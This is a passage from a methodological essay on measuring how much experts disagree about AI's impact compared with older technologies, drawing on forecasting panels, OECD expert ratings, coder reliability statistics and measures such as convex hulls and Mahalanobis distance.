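Each person's probabilities also give an average level. Among experts who answered both times, the mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' mean rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. The public's mean rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, which left it 0.81 below the experts' mean.

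All these gaps between groups are smaller than one level, which is small on a six-level scale. But the averages show little about how much individual members differ.

### How far individual experts differ

The 2026 averages could have come from experts who agreed with each other or from experts who disagreed. Every expert might have given the average answer, with 35% for level 8, 24% for level 9, 11% for level 10 and the rest below. They would then agree completely, though each would be uncertain. Alternatively, every expert might have been sure of a single level, with 35% of them choosing level 8, 24% choosing level 9 and so on. They would then disagree about as much as the averages allow.

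The Forecasting Research Institute also reports which level people considered most likely, which helps to rule out both extremes. All the experts in the first imaginary panel would choose level 8, compared with only 35% in the second. The actual share among experts who answered both times was 53%, up from 38% in 2025.

The same share sets a minimum and a maximum for how often two experts chosen at random would pick the same level. With 53% on level 8, they would match at least 33% of the time, if the other experts were spread evenly over the remaining five levels, and at most 50% of the time, if the others all chose the same level. The corresponding limits for 2025 are 22% and 53%. Agreement may have risen between the two surveys, but these figures are not enough to confirm it.

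The average probabilities give a rough upper limit on the spread of the experts' mean forecasts. Treated as a single distribution, they have a mean of 8.06 and a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.2 levels, depending on how the 30% below level 8 divides among levels 5, 6 and 7. This spread includes each expert's own uncertainty as well as disagreement between experts, so the standard deviation of their mean forecasts must be smaller. If disagreement made up half the variance, that standard deviation would be about 0.8 of a level.

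By the usual standards, a spread of 0.8 would not be extreme. With six levels, it corresponds to an r_wg of just over 0.75, and even the upper limit gives about 0.55. But each expert's score is a mean, so an expert who is undecided between 6 and 10 gets an 8, the same as one who is sure of an 8. If everyone had to choose a single level, their answers would probably be more spread out.

Individual participants also changed their answers. Over the nine months between the two surveys, 15% of participants raised their mean forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and 74% stayed within one level. Some of this change was surely a response to progress in AI. However, participants who lowered their forecasts had lived through the same period as those who raised them. They may have interpreted the news differently, or they may have found it hard to give the same answer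 twice.

Panel members' written explanations show that they disagree about AI's present level as well as its future. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that most of those with high forecasts in 2025 thought AI had already passed levels 5 and 6. Many thought it had reached level 7, and some argued that it had reached level 8 in advanced economies because it was already affecting geopolitics, energy planning and education. Those with low forecasts often put it at 5 or 6, and one called it an extension of the Internet. The views therefore ranged over at least two levels and perhaps three. If the scale is read literally, three levels is a thousandfold difference in AI's present impact.

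Mowshowitz had gone further when *On the Edge* was new, arguing that an 8.0 was "already baked in" even if AI models stopped improving, and that the improvements already in sight would take it to about 8.5. Mowshowitz thought any substantial advance beyond that would lead to a 9 and then almost certainly to a 10. Someone who reasons this way would give level 9 a low probability, because they would expect AI either to stop before it or to pass straight through it. The average expert gave level 9 more than twice the probability of level 10, so many experts evidently thought AI could stay at level 9, at least until 2040.

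### Disagreement on questions with a checkable answer

Vague levels cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the panel also disagrees about measurable quantities. The table shows the middle half of the experts' central forecasts, so a quarter of experts were at or below the lower figure and a quarter were at or above the upper one. The last column gives the share of the total variance that comes from disagreement between experts rather than from each expert's own uncertainty.

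| Question | Median | Middle half of experts | Share due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 9% to 30% | 47% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 20% | 10% to 40% | 47% |
| US sales of newly approved drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 10% to 50% | 52% |

To calculate the last column, the researchers asked each expert for a central forecast, a low value that the outcome had a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 25% chance of exceeding. They fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers and combined the distributions into one. The combined variance is the average variance within each expert's distribution plus the variance between the experts' means. Across all the questions that allowed this calculation, the variance between experts made up 51% of the total. The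 share for the public was 63%, so members of the public disagreed more than experts did, relative to how uncertain each person was.

The size of the disagreement depends on the total variance as well as on the share due to disagreement, so even experts who were all nearly certain and nearly unanimous could have a share near 50%. The total variance grows quickly as forecasts extend further into the future. For work hours assisted by AI, the combined distribution had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points for 2025, the year of the survey, and 22 points for 2030. The share due to disagreement rose from 35% to 47%. The standard deviation between experts was therefore about 3.4 points for 2025 and 15 points for 2030, more than four times as large.

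The same experts answered the same question about AI as of 2025 and as of 2030, so only the date changed. Most of their disagreement about 2030 was absent for 2025. Forecasting alone could therefore make experts disagree much more about AI in 2040 than about electricity in 1930.

Most of the panel's disagreement seems to be between people in the same profession. The researchers compared computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists in pairs on each forecast where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. However, real differences are harder to detect in these smaller groups. When asked about the pace of progress by 2030, one expert saw a "wide consensus" that AI was evolving rapidly, while another called the panel's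 rapid scenario "unhinged".

### AI compared with the Internet

The Kent Clark Center, which regularly polls prominent economists, asked its US panel in 2023 to compare AI with the Internet. Panel members responded to the statement that using AI over the next ten years would affect the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe substantially more over the following two decades than the Internet had over the past two. Of the 41 members, 38 answered, and each also said how confident they were.

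Several of them added comments. David Autor thought AI might be an even bigger deal than the Internet for industrialised countries, but was unsure it would speed up growth, because it could also do a lot of harm. Richard Thaler asked why AI should make a difference "if Internet plus smart phone did not move the needle". Larry Samuelson expected a large contribution but found the comparison hard to make so early, and Richard Schmalensee wrote that it was too early to know.

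The Internet's effect was also uncertain. Kenneth Judd expected AI to raise measured growth directly by saving on labour and other inputs, but found the effect of the Internet, with companies such as Facebook and Google, "less clear and more difficult to measure". Thaler seemed to think it was negligible. Two economists with identical forecasts for AI could vote differently because they disagreed about the Internet's effect over the previous twenty years.

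When economists are asked only to compare two technologies, their answers don't show how much they disagree about each one. Suppose one economist thinks the Internet added 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, another thinks it added 0.8, and both expect AI to add 0.7. The first would agree with the statement and the second would disagree, although their forecasts for AI are the same. To find out which technology economists disagree about more, pollsters would have to ask for a separate estimate of each.

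### Disagreement about catastrophic risks

Surveys about AI's dangers also find experts divided. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart asked AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance at 10% or more.

The same researchers agreed much more about what to do, and broadly supported giving higher priority to research on reducing the risks of AI. More than half also thought that AI's effects in areas including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. Agreement about AI therefore depends heavily on the attribute. AI would look much more divisive in a codebook that included "probability of extinction" than in one that included "needs more safety research".

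A survey about risks could compare AI with older technologies if the same people answered questions about each one. The ninth wave of the expert panel, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, allows only part of this comparison. Participants estimate the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first from any cause and then from AI alone. The difference between the two answers includes nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes besides AI, so it cannot show how much experts disagree about nuclear weapons.

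Even with a separate survey question for each technology, researchers would have to choose how to measure disagreement. Suppose two groups of forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and 5%, and the risk of a nuclear one at 0.1% and 1%. The gap is larger for AI in percentage points (4 against 0.9), but larger for nuclear weapons as a ratio (10 to 1 against 5 to 1). Percentage points are more useful for adding up expected deaths, but ratios are often a better measure of disagreement about rare events, since a gap of 0.9 points is a small difference between 50% and 50.9% but a tenfold one between 0.1% and 1%. Anyone who claims that experts disagree most about AI should show that it holds on both measures, or say which one they used and why.

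### Why these surveys do not give a ratio

Measuring excess disagreement requires the spread of the same coders' scores for AI and for past technologies. The panel provides some information on the spread for AI but none on the spread for electricity, because its members never scored electricity. The question gave electricity as an example of level 8, as Silver had decided, and the members scored AI by comparison, with no way to give electricity a different score.

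The examples may also have changed the scores for AI. If that expert expects AI to match electricity, they might enter 8 to fit the example, or 9 to fit their own view of what electricity did. The panel's version also names the Industrial Revolution as an example of level 9, which makes the steam engine hard to score. It resembles electricity, at level 8, but many people would give it much of the credit for the Industrial Revolution, at level 9.

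A panel of hundreds will contain more extreme views than a pair of writers, even if people disagree equally about everything, so the panel's range of scores can't be compared directly with the gap between two people. If scores follow a normal distribution, two people chosen at random differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the highest and lowest of 300 people differ by almost 6. In disputes over present and past impact, which avoid forecasts for 2040, members of the panel placed today's AI anywhere from level 5 or 6 to level 8, while Silver and Mowshowitz differed by only about one level on the blockchain and credit cards. The panel's range of three levels is compatible with less underlying disagreement than the one-level gap between the two writers.

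The panel could fill much of this gap by asking the same members to place steam, electricity, nuclear weapons and the Internet on the scale without showing them Silver's examples, and to place AI as it is today as well as in 2040. The scores for today's AI would be comparable with those for the older technologies, and comparing the two sets of AI scores would show how much of the disagreement comes from forecasting.

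## Why coders disagree, and which disagreements better rules remove

Coders' scores for AI can vary widely for several reasons, and better rules remove only some of them. A clearer definition will bring scores together if coders picture different systems when they read "AI", but no definition will if they hold different theories about how AI will develop. The table lists five sources of disagreement, with a test that isolates each one and a remedy.

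| Why coders disagree | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| They picture different things under "AI" | Describe one specific system to a random half of the coders, and compare the spread in the two halves | Name the system and the tasks it has to do |
| They score different dates | Ask every coder for one score as of today and another as of a year from now | State the date in every row |
| They forecast instead of reading a record | Ask about a past and a future date in the same words | Score the record and the forecast separately |
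| They use the scale differently | Have everyone score the same imaginary cases | Written anchors, or a correction based on anchoring vignettes |
| They differ in theory or values | Fix the other four, then check whether the remaining spread follows coders' answers to a separate question about theory or priorities | Report each camp's scores separately |

Most of these sources of disagreement can affect past technologies too. "Steam" could mean a pump in a coal mine or a railway engine, and electricity in 1890 differed from electricity in 1930. Forecasting is the exception, since coders normally have to forecast only for AI.

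### Experts who rated AI on tests for people

The most detailed evidence on these causes comes from AI and the Future of Skills, a project of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). OECD (2023) describes studies in which computer scientists judged whether AI could answer questions from tests designed for people. The experts did not score any older technology, so the studies cannot measure excess disagreement. But the researchers asked the experts to explain their ratings, then changed the instructions and collected new ratings.

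The table shows the standard deviation of the experts' average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Year | Experts | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult numeracy | 2016 | 11 | 22.3 |
| Adult numeracy | 2021 | 11 | 35.1 |
| Adult numeracy, new instructions | 2022 | 4 | 24.0 |
| Adult literacy and school science | 2016 to 2022 | 11 to 33 per round | 14.5 to 17.3 |

In 2021 the experts rated 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions. They chose 0% if they were sure AI could not answer a question, 100% if they were sure it could, or one of three values in between. They mostly agreed on literacy. The OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* reports that at least two-thirds of the experts who leaned towards yes or no leaned the same way on 48 of the 57 questions. On numeracy, five of the 11 experts rated AI negatively on almost every question and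 four rated it mostly positively. Even after four specialists in AI and mathematics added their ratings, two-thirds agreed on only 18 of the 56 questions.

The experts disagreed more about numeracy than about literacy, but they were also more certain about it. They answered "maybe" or "don't know" for 12% of the numeracy ratings, compared with 20% for literacy, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the split well.

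The split also made AI falsely appear to have become worse at arithmetic. Its score based on majority vote on the hardest numeracy questions fell by 35 percentage points between 2016 and 2021–22. The majorities were so thin that a single vote often decided whether a question counted as solvable.

### Different pictures of "AI"

The OECD told the experts to imagine one system that could take the whole test. Some did, but others imagined a separate system for each question or group of similar questions, and these experts generally gave higher ratings. The experts disagreed more about numeracy than literacy because the numeracy questions came in more formats, including maps, tables and graphs, so a general system would have to handle more kinds of material.

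One question required calculating a salesperson's reimbursement for a trip from a travel log, by multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a daily allowance. Some experts rated AI highly because developers could train a system on many similar tables. Others accepted that this might work for that question but gave a low rating because they doubted that a single system could also answer all the other questions. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could do, but they were rating different systems.

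Experts also interpret terms differently when they forecast. In 2025, members of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) estimated what share of new drug sales would come from "AI-discovered" drugs. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that most high forecasters interpreted the term broadly. Low forecasters tended to question whether narrow tools would count, and one asked, "do Bayesian methods and random forest count as AI?" Both are statistical methods that chemists used long before chatbots. A forecaster who includes them will report a higher share than one who leaves them out, even if both expect the same drugs to reach the market.

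A codebook could include a rule that coders write down which system they have in mind before they score it. This takes little effort, but it doesn't fully isolate the cause of disagreement, since an optimist may picture a narrow system because it supports a high score. Assigning system descriptions to coders at random avoids that problem.

### Did new instructions raise agreement?

For the 2022 numeracy round, the OECD team changed several things at once. It gave the experts a description of the skills the test measures, along with nine example questions. It asked them to outline a single system for the whole test before rating it. The old instructions had allowed one year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques. Experts considered that too little money, so the new instructions allowed the budget of a major commercial project. Experts could also ignore trivial obstacles, such as having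 to click on an answer.

The standard deviation fell from 35.1 to 24.0, but this is weak evidence that the new instructions worked. The four experts were all new, and they specialised in mathematical reasoning. AI had also changed in the nine months between the rounds, as several language models built for quantitative problems came out. With only four experts, the underlying spread could even have risen. If the experts' averages follow a normal distribution, a standard test gives a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 10 for the ratio of the two variances. The new standard deviation was also slightly above the 2016 figure of 22.3.

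Baret, Révai and colleagues reviewed the project's methods and concluded that agreement rose on literacy between 2016 and the later rounds, but not on numeracy. They added that kappa was generally low across the studies. A better experiment would have given half of a new panel the old instructions and the other half the new ones, on the same day.

### Scores for different dates

The four specialists said that the 2022 instructions were clear, yet one gave very low ratings, another gave mostly high ones and the other two were in the middle. Their discussion showed that the expert with the lowest ratings had judged the techniques that existed at the time, which could not pass the test, while the other three argued that AI was so close to passing that a development project would succeed in less than a year. The expert with the lowest ratings agreed that AI would probably pass it within a year.

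All four experts could have agreed that AI could not pass the test in September 2022 and probably would by September 2023. But the instructions required one number, and the experts based it on different points in time. The OECD team concluded that future instructions should use shorter time frames.

A codebook can keep coders from scoring AI as of different dates by including a dated row for AI and, if the future matters, a second row with a later date. If two coders disagree on a single undated row but agree on both dated rows, the date was the cause. Slow-moving technologies hardly need this precision, because two coders who scored nuclear weapons as of 2024 and 2025 would rarely enter different numbers.

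### A disagreement that ended with an event

When a date is in the future, coders still have to guess, even if the date is precise. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous mathematics problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one of them.

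| By | Lowest quarter of experts | Median | Highest quarter of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% or less | 20% | 50% or more |
| 2040 | 30% or less | 60% | 81% or more |

On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents working under its mathematicians' direction had solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the agents found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, a point at which the predicted motion becomes infinitely violent. The experts' forecasts had an interquartile range of 40 percentage points for 2030 and 51 points for 2040, but a coder answering the same question today can look up the answer.

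No codebook could have removed that disagreement in 2025, because the fact that later settled it did not yet exist. Its size in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how reliably experts can score AI's record in mathematics.

Wording accounted for some of the gap, though. Experts with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help from AI as substantial assistance, while those with low forecasts used a stricter standard, and one cited the rule that the contribution should be "likely not producible without AI". Many low forecasters also pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which made the earlier dates seem almost impossible. These experts may have been forecasting the award while others forecast the proof. LEAP did not ask the experts to answer under both readings, so how much of the 40 points came from wording is unknown.

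The forecast event itself needed a definition, because Scientific American noted that OpenAI had solved the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but not as many experts imagine it. OpenAI's proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid. This objection soon lost most of its importance for the forecast. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) discusses a heavily AI-assisted proof by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge that needs no outside force.

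Researchers can sometimes create the record themselves instead of waiting for it. The OECD's experts were partly forecasting even when they rated "current" AI, because they had to imagine adapting it to the test. So the project also commissioned researchers to run actual models. On 16 science questions that experts had rated, the language model GPT-3.5 answered 12 correctly. If average confidence above 50% counts as predicting a correct answer, the experts predicted 13 of the 16 results, only one more than a coder who said yes to every question. The project has since shifted its focus from experts' predictions to direct tests, and it uses experts mainly to choose and interpret those tests.

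### The same number with different meanings

Two coders can use the same scale differently, even when they have the same system and date in mind. In the OECD's 2016 study, some experts answered "maybe" when they did not know whether AI could solve a question, while others used it to mean a hesitant yes. The later rounds replaced "maybe" with a confidence scale, on which 50% meant complete uncertainty and 75% meant a probable yes.

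A percentage can be ambiguous too. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked experts what percentage of the panel's members would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The report on the results originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. The pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum writer titotal pointed out that this treats a forecast of the panel's votes as a belief about AI progress. A footnote described a third question, the probability that the panel would choose each scenario.

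One forecaster can honestly give three different answers to these three questions:

- **How likely is rapid progress?** The forecaster thinks 23%.
- **How likely is the panel to choose "rapid" as its most common answer?** In titotal's example, the forecaster gives this a 90% chance if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The answer is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.
- **What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?** If the forecaster expects 70% of members to do so after rapid progress and 15% otherwise, the answer is about 28%.

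Respondents probably mixed these questions up too. The full question ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. After the criticism, LEAP's researchers corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario. That description is accurate, but there is still no way to tell from it which question each respondent answered.

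The researchers asked about votes because they can check a forecast of votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. They also argued that a stubborn member who will always vote "rapid" can still usefully predict how everyone else will vote. But an expert who gives 50% might expect a well-informed panel to face an even chance of rapid progress, or might think that the members will vote almost at random. titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario directly and adding a separate, scorable question about the panel. A large gap between an expert's two answers would then show that the wording matters.

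### Differences in theory and values

Some disagreements would remain even after all the repairs described so far. LEAP asked experts what share of US electricity AI would use, a measurable quantity with a clear unit and date. Many experts with low forecasts expected more efficient chips and software to hold consumption down. Those with high forecasts mostly agreed that efficiency would improve, but thought this would make AI cheaper and so increase its use, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

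A researcher could test for this by asking a conditional question, such as how much electricity AI would use in 2030 if chips became twice as efficient. If the experts still split along their stated views on the Jevons paradox, they disagree about economics. A codebook could force agreement by requiring everyone to assume one theory, but the scores would then reflect its author's view of economics instead of the panel's. Reporting two sets of scores is more honest. Such splits may be more common with AI if its novelty leaves coders without a settled theory.

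Coders who agree on every fact can still give different scores because their values differ. Suppose two coders score "harm to society" by combining job losses and accidents, and both give AI a 4 for job losses and a 2 for accidents. If one puts 80% of the weight on job losses and the other only 20%, their totals are 3.6 and 2.4. Recalculating with equal weights removes the disagreement, since both totals become 3. Researchers can only do this if they collect the weights as well as the scores.

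### Coders who disagree with themselves

A coder may also give a different score when asked again. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested this with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each rated seven research ideas in their own field from 0 to 10, then rated another seven a few weeks later. Six ideas in each set came from an AI system. The seventh was the same human-written idea both times, but the researchers did not know it would return.

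The intraclass correlation between the two ratings of the repeated idea was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.76. The changes between the two ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so a single researcher's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could be confident that the change was more than noise. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same amount of noise alone would produce a variance of about 0.4, which is more than the invented panel's total variance of 0.25 for each past technology.

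The study is much better evidence that individual researchers are inconsistent than that their standards drifted together. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the researchers may not have become more generous. The weights they implicitly gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly either. Researchers were still inconsistent when they scored those qualities one at a time, with weighted kappa between the two occasions ranging from 0.63 for acceptability down to 0.28 for clarity.

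Inconsistency limits how far coders can agree with one another. The variance in a panel's scores has three parts: real differences between technologies (T), each coder's lasting personal views about particular technologies (P), and changes from one occasion to the next (E). Then:

agreement with one's own earlier scores = (T + P) / (T + P + E)

agreement between coders = T / (T + P + E)

Agreement between coders can never exceed coders' agreement with themselves, because a coder's lasting views help them agree with themselves but not with anyone else. Suppose the variance in scores consists of 5 parts that coders share (T), 2 parts from each coder's lasting views (P) and 3 parts that change each time a coder scores (E). Coders then agree with themselves at 0.70 and with one another at 0.50. A perfect codebook that eliminated P would raise agreement between coders only to 5/8, or 0.63. If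 each coder's score were also the average of two separate scores, E would halve and agreement would rise to 0.77.

These formulas assume that coders change their minds independently. If a dramatic product launch sways the whole panel in the same week, the coders may agree with one another more closely than with their own scores from a month earlier. Researchers should therefore ask coders to rescore a few technologies after several weeks, keeping the original date in the row so that coders who have noticed real progress in AI since then don't look inconsistent.

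### Discussion between coders

Discussion can correct misunderstandings and share facts that only one expert knows. It can also make everyone defer to the most confident person. Agreement rises in both cases, so a higher coefficient after discussion does not show that the scores have become more reliable.

The OECD studies provide less evidence than they seem to on whether discussion reduces disagreement. In 2022, 12 experts who already worked with the project rated AI on school science questions and then discussed the results, while 33 new experts rated AI on the same questions without any contact. The two groups' ratings varied by similar amounts, though the first group was somewhat more optimistic, by 5 percentage points on the easiest questions and 11 on the hardest. But the first group gave its ratings before the meeting, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of discussion. Baret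 and colleagues report that when the project invited experts to complete a survey again after discussing it, none did. Experts often said in meetings that they would now answer differently, so the ratings may include disagreements that discussion resolved.

Two panels that meet separately would provide a better test. Suppose each has four coders who start with the scores 1, 2, 4 and 5 for AI. After discussion, one panel's scores are 4, 4, 4 and 5, and the other's are 2, 2, 1 and 2. The variance within each panel has fallen from 3.33 to 0.25, but the panels' means are now 4.25 and 1.75, so the result depends on which meeting a coder attended. If both panels had ended near 4, the evidence for discussion would have been more convincing, although both could still share a mistake.

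The safest use of discussion is to improve the codebook. Coders score the technologies alone, meet to find out why they differed, and rewrite the unclear rules. New coders who did not attend the meeting then apply the revised rules independently, and researchers calculate reliability from the new coders' scores.

### Language models as coders

Language models can score hundreds of technologies cheaply, and developers can tune them to match human experts. Between their two surveys, Zhang and colleagues tuned a language model's scoring to fit the researchers' first ratings, which greatly reduced its prediction error on ideas not used for tuning. They then used the model to choose new AI-generated ideas for the second survey.

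The researchers rated the new selection 0.29 points higher on average than the old one, but their ratings of the unchanged human-written idea had also risen, by 0.44 points. After Zhang and colleagues corrected for each person's change, the improvement disappeared, leaving a difference of −0.16 (95% interval −0.77 to 0.45). The tuning may still have helped, because the interval includes a modest gain and almost half of the ideas appeared in both selections. But the result shows why a close match to one set of human scores is not enough, since the model may have learned what these people happened to think that month.

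Ten runs of one model are also not equivalent to ten independent coders, because they share the same training and can agree closely while repeating the same error. Different models are only partly independent, since developers train them on much of the same published writing. If most of that writing describes AI as "the new electricity", several models may give AI and electricity similar scores by repeating that comparison rather than by separately assessing the evidence.

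A model can still help researchers find weak points in a codebook. They could have it score AI under two definitions, or as of two dates, while keeping every other instruction the same. If the score changed a lot, the codebook would need to specify which definition or date human coders should use. The model's consistency helps here because the researchers want to measure the effect of the wording, not the disagreement among experts.

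## What it means for a technology to lie outside the historical range

A technology's scores place it at a point in a feature space with one dimension for each attribute. The historical range is the region of that space that past technologies occupy. Someone who says that AI lies outside this range could mean that AI has an extreme score on a listed attribute, an unusual combination of ordinary scores, or an important property missing from the list.

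In 1945, nuclear weapons would have scored far above every earlier weapon on explosive power, because one bomb released more than a thousand times as much energy as the largest conventional bomb of the Second World War.

Small armed drones combine two properties that older weapons rarely had together. A hobby drone carrying a grenade is cheap, like a mortar shell, and can hit a single vehicle from kilometres away, like a guided missile.

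A codebook can lack the attribute that puts a technology outside the historical range. Suppose a panel in the early 1970s had scored genetic engineering with a codebook written for machines and chemicals, which covered cost, energy use and toxicity. The scores might have looked ordinary, and none of them would have shown that a modified bacterium can multiply after it escapes.

### An example with two attributes

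The invented scores below run from 0 to 10.

| Past technology | Breadth of use | State control |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1 | 9 |
| Aviation | 3 | 7 |
| Steam | 5 | 4 |
| Encryption | 5 | 2 |
| Internet | 8 | 3 |
| Electricity | 8 | 5 |

More widely used technologies tend to be harder to control (the correlation between breadth of use and control is −0.72). The next table applies four measures to four imaginary new technologies, giving breadth first and control second.

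| New technology | Scores | Within both ranges | Inside the convex hull | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest past technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader than anything before it | (10, 5) | No | No | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| As broad as electricity, almost as controllable as nuclear weapons | (8, 8) | Yes | No | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Halfway between nuclear weapons and aviation | (2, 8) | Yes | Yes | 1.2 | 1.4 |
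| Middling on both attributes | (5, 6) | Yes | Yes | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The simplest measure is the range on each attribute, which here runs from 1 to 8 for breadth and from 2 to 9 for control. By this measure, only the technology with a breadth of 10 lies outside the historical range. Checking each range separately can miss many new combinations of values. *Here be dragons* (Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber, 2014) compared the climates where an Australian shrub grows with climates elsewhere, and found that of 10,785 places within the known range on every climate variable, 6,617 (61%) had a new combination of values.

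### The convex hull

The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the past cases. With one attribute, it is the interval from the lowest score to the highest. With two, it is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around pins that mark the cases on a plot. In the example, its corners are nuclear weapons, encryption, the Internet and electricity, and steam and aviation lie inside.

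A point is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of past cases, with no negative weights. The technology at (2, 8) is inside because its scores are the equally weighted average of those for nuclear weapons and aviation. No weighted average gives (8, 8), because an average breadth of 8 requires putting all the weight on electricity and the Internet, which score only 5 and 3 for control.

Political scientists use the hull to judge whether historical data can support an answer to a "what if" question. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2006) asked what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996. That case fell outside the hull of their data because the data contained no autocracies similar enough to Canada, while Poland as an autocracy in 1990 fell inside. When they switched every full democracy to autocracy and every autocracy to full democracy,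 71.6% of 5,814 country-years fell outside the hull.

Models that fit past data equally well can disagree about technologies far from that data. Suppose two forecasters predict how many years a technology will go unregulated. Their rules agree at the centre of the past data, but one prediction changes by at most 2 years per point of distance and the other by at most 3. The forecasts can then differ by up to 5 years one point from the centre and by up to 20 years four points away. King and Zeng proved this kind of limit for a broad class of models. The limit is a maximum, so the forecasts may still agree.

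### Distance from the average and from the nearest case

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case is from the average of the past cases, allowing for how much each attribute varies and how the attributes move together. For two attributes:

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Here a and b are the new technology's distances from the two averages, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation. Technologies at (2, 8) and (8, 8) are the same straight-line distance from the average point, (5, 5). Their Mahalanobis distances differ, at 1.2 and 3.0 respectively, because (2, 8) follows the usual trade-off between breadth and control, while (8, 8) goes against it.

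A technology can be close to the average, and well inside the hull, without resembling any past case. The technology at (5, 6) is 2 points from steam, its nearest neighbour, so it is as isolated as the one at (10, 5). In *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals, Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) list the inability to detect empty regions as a weakness of both ranges and hulls.

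Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed a nearest-case measure for environmental maps. They rescale the attributes, weight them by importance, and then divide the distance from a new case to the nearest known case by the average distance between known cases. Without the rescaling and weighting, which matter little here, this ratio is 0.62 for (8, 8) and 0.41 for both (10, 5) and (5, 6).

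They calculate the index for each known case as if it were new, and use the 95th percentile as the cutoff. In 972 simulated mapping tasks, prediction errors within this cutoff were close to those expected from testing on known cases, while errors beyond it were considerably larger. The cutoff for the six technologies is 0.58, and only the new technology at (8, 8) exceeds it. But *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software for assessing such maps, describes a later version of the rule that uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. This raises the cutoff to 0.73, and all four new technologies fall within it. Six cases are too few to settle how high the index must be for a technology to count as far from them.

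### Few technologies and many attributes

If there are no more technologies than attributes, the hull has no volume. Two technologies scored on two attributes form a line segment, and three scored on three attributes form a flat triangle. A new technology with finely graded scores would almost certainly fall outside it. Mahalanobis distance can't be calculated in this case, because the formula would require dividing by zero.

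Vermeer's RAND table has four technologies and four attributes. With yes-or-no scores, a new technology is inside the hull only if it exactly matches a past one. If AI scores yes on all four attributes, it matches nuclear technology and is inside. Changing its score for physical assets to no puts it outside. Changing high barriers to no as well puts it back inside, because it then matches encryption.

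Having a few more technologies than attributes helps less than one might expect. Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, give a new proof of Wendel's formula for the chance that the exact centre of a symmetric distribution lies outside the hull of n random cases scored on d attributes. The formula adds up the number of ways to choose 0, 1, 2 and so on up to d − 1 items from n − 1, then divides by 2 to the power n − 1. For ten past technologies it gives:

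| Attributes | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the centre is outside | 2% | 9% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 91% |

If the codebook had seven attributes, a perfectly typical technology would fall outside the historical range nine times in ten. Most new technologies would be less typical, so they would fall outside even more often.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) presents the general result that, for cases spread evenly through a ball, the number needed to keep a new case inside the hull grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 100 dimensions, the threshold in the theorem is about 11 trillion cases. The paper also reports tests on real images from the ImageNet collection. With a million training images, 81% of new images fell inside the hull when the tests used 10 randomly chosen dimensions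 of a random projection, 48% with 20 and 22% with 30.

Attributes that duplicate one another are less of a problem. Balestriero and colleagues show that the chance of a new case falling outside the historical range depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, so an attribute that is an exact weighted sum of others has no effect. An attribute related to the others by a curve still adds a dimension.

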